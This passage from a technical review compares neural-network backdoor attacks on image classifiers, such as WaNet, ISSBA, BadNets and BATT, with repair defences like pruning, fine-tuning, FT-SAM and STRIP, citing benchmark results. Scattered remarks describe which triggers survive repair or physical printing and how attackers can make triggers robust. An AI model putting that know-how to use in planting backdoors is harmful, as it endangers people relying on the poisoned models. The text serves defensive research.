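To find such neurons, ANP gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

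where w and b are the weights and biases, and L is the loss on clean images. The first term keeps the masked model accurate, while the second penalises errors under the worst noise. If noise in a neuron does a lot of harm and clean images hardly need that neuron, lowering its mask reduces the total. ANP alternates between one step that makes the noise worse and one that improves the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, in any layer, without fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the 500 images in Wu and Wang's main tests were enough to set the masks.

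ANP lowered the ASR below 1% in five of Wu and Wang's six CIFAR-10 tests, including those with BadNets and Input-Aware, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. With Blended, however, reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.1 left an ASR of 65%, and keeping ε at 0.4 but taking ten noise steps per round instead of one left 31%. Clean accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases, so a defender would have had no warning. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack such as BadNets, because they found that similar values worked across attacks.

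### CLP: channels that can amplify small changes

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. For a channel that computes 3a + 4b, K is √(3² + 4²) = 5. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced CLP, which applies this idea to each channel separately. A trigger has to change the classification through a limited change to the image, so a channel that can amplify changes unusually strongly is suspicious.

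CLP uses an upper bound on this constant, the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), which depends only on the weights. Xu and Koffas use the same bound in their attack, and treat a channel as suspicious if its bound is more than three standard deviations above the mean for its layer.

CLP prunes the channels with high bounds and needs no training or images. But a defender who has no images can't check how much the pruning has reduced clean accuracy.

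### RNP: damaging the model to expose the backdoor

In Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the defender first trains the model to forget how to classify clean images (*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, 2023). This damages the neurons used for normal classification but largely spares the backdoor neurons. The model then tends to assign clean images to the attacker's target class, which reveals that class to the defender.

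The defender next restores the model's accuracy on the same images, this time adjusting whole filters. Filters that carry the backdoor hinder this recovery because they push clean images towards the target class. Xu and Koffas explain that recovery therefore silences them. RNP identifies the backdoor filters as those that survive forgetting but are silenced during recovery, and prunes them.

### The early case for resistance

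Fine-Pruning was the usual pruning defence when WaNet and ISSBA appeared, and both papers tested their attacks against it. If ISSBA's backdoor shares neurons with the clean task, as Li and colleagues suggested, then training on an ordinary poisoned dataset produces the overlap that Liu and colleagues had to build in deliberately.

Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet photographs and on faces. Removing 20% of the layer's neurons sharply reduced the ASR of BadNets and brought that of Blended below 10%, but ISSBA's stayed above 95%. This is light pruning by the standards of the original Fine-Pruning tests, where even simple triggers survived the loss of 20% of the channels. A second experiment, on a VGG-16 model trained on ImageNet, is more persuasive because 60% pruning brought Blended's ASR below 10% while ISSBA's remained above 95%.

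Nguyen and Tran gradually pruned one layer of WaNet models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA (photographs of faces). They found no pruning level on any of the four datasets at which clean accuracy was considerably higher than the attack success rate, so pruning could not stop the attack without ruining the model. They inferred from this that WaNet has no dominant backdoor neurons.

Neither paper mentions fine-tuning the pruned models. Both describe their tests as Fine-Pruning, but they seem to have tested only its first three steps.

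### Later results on CIFAR-10

Xu and Koffas obtained nearly the opposite result. The table shows the ASR of their CIFAR-10 models after each pruning method. Fine-Pruning used clean images equal to 5% of the training set, ANP and RNP used 1%, and CLP used none.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
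| Blended | 100% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Input-Aware | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 7.4% |

All four methods nearly eliminated WaNet and Input-Aware, and only Fine-Pruning left BppAttack with an ASR above 6%. Average clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points for WaNet, 0.4 for Input-Aware and 1.2 for BppAttack, compared with 3.9 for BadNets.

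Averages across the four methods can mislead, because a defender can choose which method to use. ANP removed all five backdoors, so a defender who used it would have seen no important difference between patches and hidden triggers. The averages do show that the three sample-specific backdoors were much less sensitive to the choice of method.

Results for the other seven attacks in the study suggest that invisibility doesn't make a backdoor easy to prune. Narcissus and AdvDoor both add a faint, fixed perturbation to the image, and their average ASRs after pruning were 84.5% and 44.6%. The 12 existing attacks divide more neatly by what the attacker controls. The six that only poison data each kept an average ASR of at least 33.9%. The six in which the attacker runs the training or edits the weights, including WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack, each kept at most 28.4%.

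Giving the attacker more control over training doesn't necessarily make a backdoor weaker. Grond, the repair-resistant attack by Xu and Koffas, also requires that control, and its average attack success rate after pruning was 91.7%.

### Why the WaNet tests disagree

Fine-tuning probably explains part of the conflict over WaNet. Xu and Koffas used BackdoorBench's version of Fine-Pruning, which fine-tunes the model after pruning, and in the same study fine-tuning alone reduced WaNet's ASR to 1%. The 4.6% in the table is therefore weak evidence about whether pruning dormant channels works against WaNet. The dataset can't explain the conflict, because both studies used CIFAR-10.

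ANP and CLP are a better test of pruning, since neither fine-tunes the model. After ANP, the WaNet model had a clean accuracy of 91.1% and an ASR of 0.5%. After CLP, the figures were 91.5% and 2.1%. So pruning alone can bring a WaNet model's ASR close to zero and leave its clean accuracy above 91%, at least for the models that Xu and Koffas trained.

The methods also differ in where they prune. Nguyen and Tran pruned a single layer, while ANP and CLP can remove channels throughout the network. Wu and Wang showed that the choice of layer can matter a lot. In a small backdoored MNIST network, pruning two neurons in the second layer left an ASR of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 99.0%, while pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.4% and cut clean accuracy to 92.5%.

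But the choice of layer probably isn't the whole explanation, because FeatureRE's repair disabled WaNet within a single layer and barely affected clean accuracy.

I think the more important difference is how the methods rank channels, because a channel can be active on clean images without being necessary for classifying them. A warp rearranges existing image content, so the channels that respond to it may well respond to ordinary edges and shapes too. Fine-Pruning would leave such channels until late, while ANP and CLP could remove them early. This would reconcile the two results, though neither study tested it directly. Nguyen and Tran's experiment is good evidence that ranking by dormancy failed on their models, but it doesn't rule out a small group of neurons essential to the backdoor.

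### ISSBA and the BackdoorBench results

Xu and Koffas did not test ISSBA, which may not behave like WaNet. The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests it with Fine-Pruning and ANP, but not with CLP or RNP. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 for PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18, at two poisoning rates. Both methods used clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

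| Attack | Fine-Pruning, 5% poisoned | Fine-Pruning, 10% poisoned | ANP, 5% poisoned | ANP, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.5% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 98.9% | 99.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| ISSBA | 87.1% | 83.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| WaNet | 26.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Input-Aware | 52.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

ISSBA also resisted Fine-Pruning in the benchmark, which used a different dataset and included fine-tuning. Its ASR before repair was 94.9% at the lower poisoning rate and 97.9% at the higher one, so Fine-Pruning achieved little. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Baoyuan Wu was a corresponding author of both the ISSBA paper and the benchmark.

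ANP, however, almost completely removed ISSBA, and recovered accuracy was about 80%. Fine-Pruning reduced Input-Aware's ASR to 0.04% at the higher poisoning rate, but recovered accuracy was only 44.5%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ISSBA resists Fine-Pruning because its triggers are sample-specific, because Blended uses the same trigger every time and resisted even more strongly. Blended had been easy to prune in Li and colleagues' tests, where the trigger was a small, faint square in one corner. Wu and colleagues instead blended a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, and Xu and Koffas did the same with random noise. Covering the whole image may help a trigger survive Fine-Pruning, but it isn't sufficient, because WaNet also alters the whole image.

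There is also little sign that ISSBA shares more neurons with the clean task than BadNets does. If it did, removing it should lower clean accuracy more. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 and 6.3 points in the ISSBA models at the two poisoning rates, and by 5.4 and 7.2 points in the BadNets models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmark let ANP prune until clean accuracy had fallen by up to 10%, which may have made the drops more similar.

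The benchmark also shows that Fine-Pruning's results are unstable. At a 5% poisoning rate, Fine-Pruning left BadNets with a lower ASR than WaNet or Input-Aware. Xu and Koffas found the reverse at the same rate, using code from the same benchmark. In Wu and Wang's own run, Fine-Pruning also worked better against the patch trigger, leaving BadNets with an ASR of 5.3% and Input-Aware with 20.7%. Across the three studies, BadNets' ASR on CIFAR-10 after Fine-Pruning ranged from 5% to 72%.

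Differences in how the groups trained the attacked models could explain this. Xu and Koffas trained theirs for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while Wu and colleagues generally used 100. Before repair, Wu and colleagues' BadNets model had an ASR of 88.7%, compared with 100% for Xu and Koffas's. Chance may also contribute, because the benchmark's main tables come from a single random seed.

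I therefore put little weight on the contrast between 71.7% for BadNets and 4.6% for WaNet under Fine-Pruning. Without Fine-Pruning, the averages in Xu and Koffas's table are 21.3% for BadNets and 19.6% for Blended, against 1.9% for WaNet, 0.6% for Input-Aware and 3.6% for BppAttack. The remaining gap is smaller but still substantial, and it comes from CLP failing against BadNets, RNP failing against Blended, and a modest remainder of BadNets after RNP. All of these results are from one study.

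The results also depend on the architecture. With VGG-19 at a 10% poisoning rate, every attack in the table above, including WaNet, still had an ASR of at least 73% after Fine-Pruning. ANP reduced ISSBA to 1.2% on DenseNet-161 but only to 58.6% on MobileNetV3-Large, where it left Blended at 95.0% and had no effect on Input-Aware. The MobileNetV3-Large results may be due more to a poor choice of ε than to the strength of these backdoors. Wu and Wang had found that ε = 0.4 was too large for the related MobileNet-V2 and halved it, but Wu and colleagues kept 0.4 for every architecture.

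## Fine-tuning: retraining the model on clean data

Fine-Pruning ends by training the pruned model on clean images, and this last step can account for most of the backdoor removal. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested CIFAR-10 models before and after this step. Pruning alone left WaNet with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% and ISSBA with 98.5%, even though it had lowered clean accuracy to between 80% and 84%. Fine-tuning the pruned models then lowered WaNet's ASR to 0.7% and ISSBA's to 20.3%. This supports the suspicion that pruning contributed little to Fine-Pruning's success against WaNet in Xu and Koffas's study.

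Ordinary fine-tuning skips the pruning. The defender simply continues to train the suspect model on the repair set, with correct labels:

min over w of (1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w is the model's weights, and L is the loss on each of the n clean images. The formula has no term for the trigger, so the defender is counting on the weights to change in ways that remove the backdoor while training on clean images preserves the model's other behavior.

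### Why clean images can leave a backdoor alone

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that weight. For a weight that links a neuron in the last hidden layer to the output for the correct class, the gradient is

(p − 1) × a

where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class, and a is the neuron's output. Suppose a = 2. If the model is only 60% sure of the correct class, the gradient is −0.8. If it is 99% sure, the gradient is −0.02, and training changes the weight one-fortieth as much. If the neuron is silent on clean images, a is zero, and the weight doesn't change at all.

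A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because clean images barely activate its neurons, which is the assumption behind Fine-Pruning. It can also survive because the model already classifies the repair set so well that every neuron's gradient is small.

Zhu and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning does little to remove a backdoor because the model already fits clean data well. They fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and its ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added to an image. The gradients were small for all the neurons, and not unusually small for those with the highest TAC, as would be expected if the backdoor survived mainly because its neurons were inactive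 on clean images. The test covered only one model, one layer and one batch of 256 images, so inactive neurons could still matter for other attacks.

The pruning test suggests the same thing. Fine-tuning alone left Blended at 82.2% and ISSBA at 90.0%, but fine-tuning after pruning left them at 8.3% and 20.3%. Pruning alone had not weakened either backdoor, but it had made the models err on clean images again, which presumably gave fine-tuning larger errors to correct.

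Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their finding that fine-tuning sometimes works better at a higher poisoning rate. Their example is an attack that adds its trigger only to images already in the target class. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoored model classified 99% of the repair images correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' outputs little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the outputs much more. This example is unusual because 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is the entire target class, so the model had seen no clean picture of that class and clearly had something to learn from the repair images.

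### How the stronger methods force a larger change

The methods below add a second source of error, so that fine-tuning changes the weights even when the model classifies the clean images well.

**NAD**, or neural attention distillation, uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, in the ordinary way. The other copy, the student, then learns to classify the clean images while imitating the teacher's inner layers:

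min over the student's weights of [ L + β Σ D(A_teacher, A_student) ]

A is a layer's attention map, which combines the strength of all channels at each position in the image. D is the distance between the two maps, and the sum runs over several layers. In the benchmark *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), the teacher trains for 10 epochs and the student for up to 20.

NAD's weakness is that its teacher comes from ordinary fine-tuning and may still have the backdoor. Its results also depend on β. When Wu and colleagues varied β, high values severely reduced clean accuracy, while low values did not remove the Blended backdoor.

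**I-BAU** alternates between attacking the model and repairing it:

min over w of max over δ of (1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step searches for one small change δ that causes as much error as possible when added to every clean image. The outer step trains the model to label the changed images correctly. A backdoor is an easy way to cause errors on many images at once, so δ may activate it even if δ looks nothing like the attacker's trigger.

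**FT-SAM** disturbs the weights instead of the images. Zhu and colleagues designed it after observing that neurons with a high TAC also tend to have large weights. Its objective is

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

where T is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute value of each weight, and ρ limits the disturbance. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient g on a batch of clean images.
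2. Shift the weights by ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖, which approximately maximises the loss within the limit.
3. Calculate a new gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

The matrix T makes the method shift large weights more. If two weights have the same gradient but one is three times as large, the formula shifts the larger one nine times as far. The shifted model makes more errors on clean images than the original, so the new gradient isn't close to zero. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the neurons' weights, while FT-SAM shrank them overall and changed the largest most.

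**FST**, or feature shift tuning, pushes the model away from its old solution. It adds a penalty for similarity between the old and new weights of the final layer:

min over w of [ L(w) + α⟨v, v₀⟩ ], with ‖v‖ = ‖v₀‖

The vector v₀ holds the final layer's original weights, and v holds the new ones. Their inner product ⟨v, v₀⟩ is large when they point in similar directions. Fixing the length of v prevents the method from lowering the penalty just by making the weights larger in the opposite direction. For the model to stay accurate with a different final layer, the earlier layers have to change the features they produce.

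**BTI-DBF(U)** unlearns the trigger that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. If G is the network that imitates this trigger, the objective is

min over w of [ L(f_w(x), y) + L(f_w(G(x)), y) ]

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second trains it to ignore the imitation.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Xu and Koffas tested ordinary fine-tuning and all of these methods except NAD. They gave BTI-DBF(U) clean data equal to 5% of the training set and the others 1%. Each cell in the table shows the remaining ASR, followed by the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

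| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST | BTI-DBF(U) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 44.0% (−2.1) | 2.8% (−1.1) | 76.0% (−0.5) | 13.1% (−0.7) | 13.1% (−1.9) | 29.8% (−1.3) |
| Blended | 99.6% (−2.8) | 1.7% (−1.9) | 8.8% (−2.6) | 100.0% (−1.0) | 100.0% (−2.6) | 62.0% (−2.2) |
| WaNet | 1.0% (−2.5) | 1.0% (−2.7) | 0.8% (−5.6) | 0.0% (−1.4) | 4.9% (−3.3) | 1.6% (−3.1) |
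| Input-Aware | 2.2% (−2.1) | 2.9% (−0.7) | 15.7% (−4.5) | 0.0% (−1.6) | 1.6% (−3.3) | 4.5% (−2.4) |
| BppAttack | 3.4% (−2.8) | 1.0% (−2.8) | 6.5% (−2.1) | 26.8% (−1.0) | 2.7% (−3.6) | 8.1% (−2.5) |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the three sample-specific backdoors, but only about half of BadNets' effect and almost none of Blended's. A defender who tried only fine-tuning would conclude that fixed triggers are far harder to remove than sample-specific ones.

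That difference nearly disappears with FT-SAM, which left all five backdoors with an ASR between 1.0% and 2.9% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than three points. The averages in the last column therefore mostly reflect how often the other methods failed on BadNets and Blended.

The ranking of attacks also changes with the repair method. I-BAU did much better against Blended than against BadNets, while FST did the reverse. FST also left more of BppAttack than of BadNets. BTI-DBF(U) had no effect on Blended, although BTI-DBF's inventors had reported that it identified Blended's target class every time. Knowing the target class apparently doesn't guarantee a trigger reconstruction good enough for unlearning.

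As with pruning, the results correspond to what the attacker controls. After ordinary fine-tuning, the six attacks that only poison data all kept an ASR of at least 44%, while the six in which the attacker runs the training or edits the weights fell to about 10% or less. Grond is again the exception, at 94.3%.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested FT-SAM more recently in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and used a larger repair set, 5% of the training data. FT-SAM left attack success rates of 2.8% for BadNets, 4.5% for Blended, 1.3% for WaNet and 1.0% for Input-Aware, and clean accuracy fell by about one point or less. These results are close to Xu and Koffas's, so they make it more credible that FT-SAM narrows the gap. That finding is less secure for other models and data. On the deeper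 ResNet-50, FT-SAM left BadNets at 26.3% and the other three attacks at 6.1% or less, and on traffic signs it failed completely against BadNets.

FST was much less consistent. It left BadNets at 100% in Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test but at 13.1% in Xu and Koffas's. Blended ended at 36.2% in the first test and 100% in the second. WaNet and Input-Aware ended below 3% in both.

Iwahana and colleagues also propose their own repair, which searches for the backdoor's effect on the features just before the final layer. For each class, it calculates the smallest single change to those features that would make the model assign every clean image to that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is likely the backdoor's target. The repair then fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly even when that change is applied to their features.

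The target class stood out for all four attacks, and slightly more for WaNet and Input-Aware than for BadNets and Blended. The repair left WaNet at 0.5%, Input-Aware at 0.4%, Blended at 1.7% and BadNets at 10.9%. Here too, the hidden triggers were no harder to find or remove than the patch.

### What the accuracy costs measure

In Xu and Koffas's table, repair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.1 points for WaNet and 1.3 for BadNets. Much of WaNet's loss came from I-BAU, which lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while ordinary fine-tuning achieved the same result with a loss of 2.5. WaNet's higher average therefore may not mean that its backdoor is more entangled with the model's normal function. Repairs that lose little accuracy can also fail completely. FST lowered the Blended model's accuracy by only one point, but the trigger still worked every time.

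Fine-tuning's effect on accuracy also depends on how the attacker trained the model. *TARE* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, a model trained without a backdoor but with BackdoorBench's settings for the WaNet attack gained 4.5 points of accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1 from NAD. Those settings never lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When the learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve, neither method had a measurable effect on accuracy.

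Fine-tuning was apparently finishing the first model's training. In a benchmark that compares accuracy before and after repair, the resulting gain in accuracy would count as an effect of the defence. If fine-tuning is weak mainly because well-trained models have little left to correct, it should change an undertrained model more. BackdoorBench's training schedule could therefore be part of the reason its WaNet models lose their backdoor so easily.

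### ISSBA resists ordinary fine-tuning, as Blended does

Of the six attacks, ISSBA is the only sample-specific one that works by poisoning data alone. Xu and Koffas's table doesn't include it, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with BackdoorBench's default settings. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained PreAct-ResNet18 models, and repaired them with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The cells again show the remaining ASR and the change in clean accuracy.

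| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | NAD | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.7% (−1.5) | 2.0% (−3.0) | 4.5% (−4.4) | 1.6% (+0.4) |
| Blended | 97.7% | 82.2% (−1.0) | 55.0% (−1.4) | 6.0% (−5.2) | 4.9% (−1.0) |
| ISSBA | 97.1% | 90.0% (−0.4) | 70.8% (−0.7) | 2.9% (−6.4) | 2.8% (−0.8) |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% (+0.3) | 0.7% (+0.3) | 0.9% (−2.1) | 1.0% (+0.1) |
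| Input-Aware | 98.4% | 65.9% (−1.0) | 10.4% (+0.1) | 8.9% (−4.1) | 1.1% (−0.3) |

Like Blended, ISSBA resisted ordinary fine-tuning and NAD. It kept even more of its ASR than Blended did, while WaNet lost almost all of its. So a trigger that varies from image to image is not necessarily easy to remove by fine-tuning. The stronger methods, I-BAU and FT-SAM, removed ISSBA too, though I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by more than six points.

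Fine-tuning on more clean data weakened the ISSBA backdoor but did not remove it. With a repair set of 1% of the training data, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. With 10%, or 5,000 images, it still succeeded 65.3% of the time.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports a conflicting result for NAD, which cut ISSBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 2.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points, compared with 0.7 in Zhu and colleagues' test. The most likely explanation is a more aggressive setting, such as a larger β, since Wu and colleagues found that strong distillation removes more of the backdoor but also reduces accuracy more. If so, ISSBA's resistance to NAD depends partly on how much accuracy the defender will give up.

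This evidence is also old and comes from a small group of researchers. Baoyuan Wu co-authored the ISSBA and BackdoorBench papers and is the corresponding author on the FT-SAM paper. Newer comparisons don't help much, because Iwahana and colleagues leave out ISSBA and the main tests in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* cover only BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware.

Zhu and colleagues' results also weaken the division by attacker control. Ordinary fine-tuning removed BadNets, which only poisons data, but left Input-Aware, which requires control of training, mostly intact. Xu and Koffas found the opposite for both. The size of the repair set doesn't explain the conflict. When Zhu and colleagues used 1% of the training data, as Xu and Koffas had, fine-tuning still left BadNets at only 6.1% and Input-Aware at 69.5%. The studies also differ in poisoning rate, architecture and how the attacked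 models were trained, any of which could explain the conflict.

The two studies agree only that ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminates WaNet but does little against Blended, and that FT-SAM brings the success rate of every attack in the two tables below 5%. The order of BadNets and Input-Aware is unsettled.

### BATT, a geometric trigger that resisted fine-tuning

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a geometric trigger that, unlike WaNet's, wasn't easy to remove, at least in the paper's own tests. The attacker rotates an image by 16 degrees or moves it six pixels to the right, and labels it as the target class. The altered pictures look natural because real photographs are often tilted or off-centre. The attacker only poisons the training data, 5% of it in these experiments.

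The rest of the training set gets smaller random changes, up to 10 degrees of rotation or three pixels of movement, and keeps its true labels. This serves the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode, but imperfectly, since angles close to 16 degrees can also activate the backdoor.

On German traffic signs, the rotation and movement versions both had an ASR above 99.9%, and fine-tuning hardly reduced it, even after 30 epochs. NAD worked against BadNets, cutting its ASR to 0.2%, but left both versions at 99.99%. MCR, a repair method that looks for a better model on a path between two sets of weights, lowered the ASR only to 62.0% for rotation and 64.5% for movement.

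BATT counts as sample-specific under the same convention as WaNet. So neither a geometric trigger nor pixel changes that vary between images is enough to make a backdoor fragile. BATT may be less fragile than WaNet because its trigger is stronger. It moves the whole picture by six pixels out of 32, while WaNet's offsets average less than one pixel. Another possible reason is that BATT's victim trains the model in the normal way.

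The evidence that BATT survives repair comes from the attack's inventors, who had an interest in showing that it does. They also didn't test I-BAU or FT-SAM, the two methods that removed ISSBA after ordinary fine-tuning and NAD had failed. Their results show that a natural-looking geometric trigger can withstand weak repair, but whether it can withstand strong repair is still unknown.

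## Changing the input: augmentation, compression and resizing

A trigger as slight as WaNet's warp may not reach the classifier intact. Apps resize and compress the pictures people upload, cameras blur them, and a defender can alter them on purpose.

The term "augmentation" is confusing here because people apply the same operations at three points. Whoever trains a model usually crops, flips or rotates the training images at random to add variety. If some of those images carry a trigger, the trigger changes too, which affects whether the model learns the backdoor and which versions of the trigger activate it. A defender can also augment the repair set during fine-tuning. This affects the repaired weights but doesn't alter any triggers, because the repair set contains none. Finally, a user can transform each incoming image just before the model classifies it. That may destroy the trigger,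 but it doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor still works whenever a trigger survives the transformation.

Of these methods, only augmentation during repair changes a finished model. If a trigger fails after the input is compressed, that is not direct evidence of whether the backdoor would survive pruning or fine-tuning.

### What each operation does to the trigger

The entries below follow from how the operations work. They describe changes to the image, not measured changes in the attack success rate (ASR).

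| Operation | Patch | Warp (WaNet) | Hidden noise (ISSBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Moves to the other side | Becomes its mirror image | Becomes its mirror image |
| Small shift or crop | Moves or leaves the frame | Moves with little change in shape | Moves with the picture |
| Shrinking and enlarging | Softens | Stays, but edges that reveal it soften | Loses fine detail |
| Blur | Softens, and fades if the blur is wide | Stays, but edges that reveal it soften | Partly averages out |
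| JPEG compression | Mostly stays | Mostly stays, with less edge detail | Loses high frequencies |
| Blending with another image | Fades but keeps its place | Mixes with unwarped content | Fades into the other image's texture |

A strong, compact trigger can survive blurring better than a faint one. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. The centre of a solid white 3 × 3 patch stays white. Hidden noise that alternates between +11 and −11 like a chessboard shrinks to about 1.2 in size, because each block has five values of one sign and four of the other. ISSBA's noise is less regular than a chessboard and would lose less, but its fine detail shrinks for the same reason. JPEG has a similar effect because it stores fine patterns less precisely than coarse ones.

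Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel hardly changes WaNet's warp at any given place, because the warp's control points are about ten pixels apart. Flipping the image mirrors the warp's random field, which produces a different warp. Whether the model still responds depends on whether it was trained on flipped triggers.

### Augmentation while the model learns the backdoor

Models usually learn triggered images faster than clean ones, because a trigger is simpler than the appearance of a cat or a ship. Wu and colleagues found an exception in BadNets, where the loss on triggered training images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the final model had a high ASR. They suggest the patch is too small to withstand augmentation. This is plausible, since a random crop can remove a corner patch, but they did not report a run without augmentation to test it.

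Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, had already designed a patch trigger to avoid this problem. They copied the pattern to all four corners and mirrored the copies so that a flip leaves the trigger unchanged. A crop still leaves part of it visible. An attacker can get this kind of robustness just by supplying the altered images, without controlling training.

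Augmentation can also help the attacker by teaching the model to respond to several versions of a trigger. Wu and colleagues trained models with the BadNets patch in one position and tested them with it in another. On CIFAR-10, a patch learned in the top left corner also worked in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. Random left-right flips during training could explain this, since they would show the model the patch on both sides. Distance can't explain it, because the top right and bottom left corners of a square image are equally far from the top left. But the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, so flips could fully explain it only if the CIFAR-100 training omitted them.

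Nguyen and Tran trained their WaNet models with random crops and rotations on all four datasets, and with flips on CIFAR-10. If these changes were applied after the warp, the models were also trained on shifted, rotated or mirrored versions of it with the attacker's label. The backdoor may therefore survive such changes better than the fixed warping field suggests.

### Augmentation during repair

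Augmenting the repair set could make fine-tuning stronger. Random crops and flips make the clean images harder to classify, so they should produce larger gradients and change the weights more. They also add variety to a small repair set, which may protect clean accuracy.

A defender could choose augmentations that resemble a suspected trigger. For example, fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with random warps might teach a model to ignore warping. This may leave a WaNet backdoor largely intact, though, because WaNet's noise mode has already trained the model on similar images.

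These effects are inferences. None of the analyses Wu and colleagues describe compares the same repair with and without augmentation, which is the comparison a defender would need. DeepSweep, a defence from 2021, fine-tunes the model on transformed clean images and then transforms incoming images as well. A fall in ASR after both steps doesn't show how much of the backdoor the fine-tuning removed.

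### Blending and STRIP

STRIP, a detector from 2019, blends a suspicious image with a series of clean images from different classes. Blending should obscure the content of an ordinary image, so the model's predictions should vary. But if a patch trigger remains active in every blend, the model keeps predicting the target class.

STRIP measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i. If a ten-class model gives the target class 99% and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it divides the probability evenly among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. STRIP flags an input when the entropy across its mixtures is unusually low.

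Nguyen and Tran found that WaNet's entropies under STRIP were in the same range as those of clean models. They explain that blending changes the image content and breaks the warp. The trigger evades STRIP because it stops working, which is evidence that it is fragile under blending. Blending isn't a practical defence, though, because a model can't reliably recognise the original object in a blended picture.

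### Photographs of screens and prints

Photographing an image introduces several distortions at once, including blur, colour changes, and slight shifts in position and scale. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. Their model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target class.

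That is 48 successes out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to over 99%. The test shows that a warp can survive being photographed, but it included no other triggers, so it doesn't show that a warp survives better than they do. The printed example is a CIFAR-10 image, only 32 pixels wide. When the image is enlarged on a screen, each original pixel may cover many camera pixels, so even a half-pixel warp could remain measurable in the photograph.

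Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers*, compared several attacks on larger images, 224 pixels wide. They printed three triggered images per class and photographed the prints with a phone. One dataset had 15 breeds of dog and the other had 11 kinds of food, so each result is based on at most 45 triggered images for dogs or 33 for food. The models appear to be those with a 10% poisoning rate, for which every attack in the table had an ASR of at least 88% before printing.

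| Attack | Dogs, clean accuracy | Dogs, ASR | Food, clean accuracy | Food, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78% | 2% | 57% | 10% |
| Blended | 83% | 26% | 77% | 27% |
| ISSBA | 80% | 19% | 60% | 43% |
| WaNet | 40% | 74% | 16% | 87% |
| BppAttack | 69% | 5% | 57% | 3% |
| Input-Aware | 78% | 0% | 53% | 0% |

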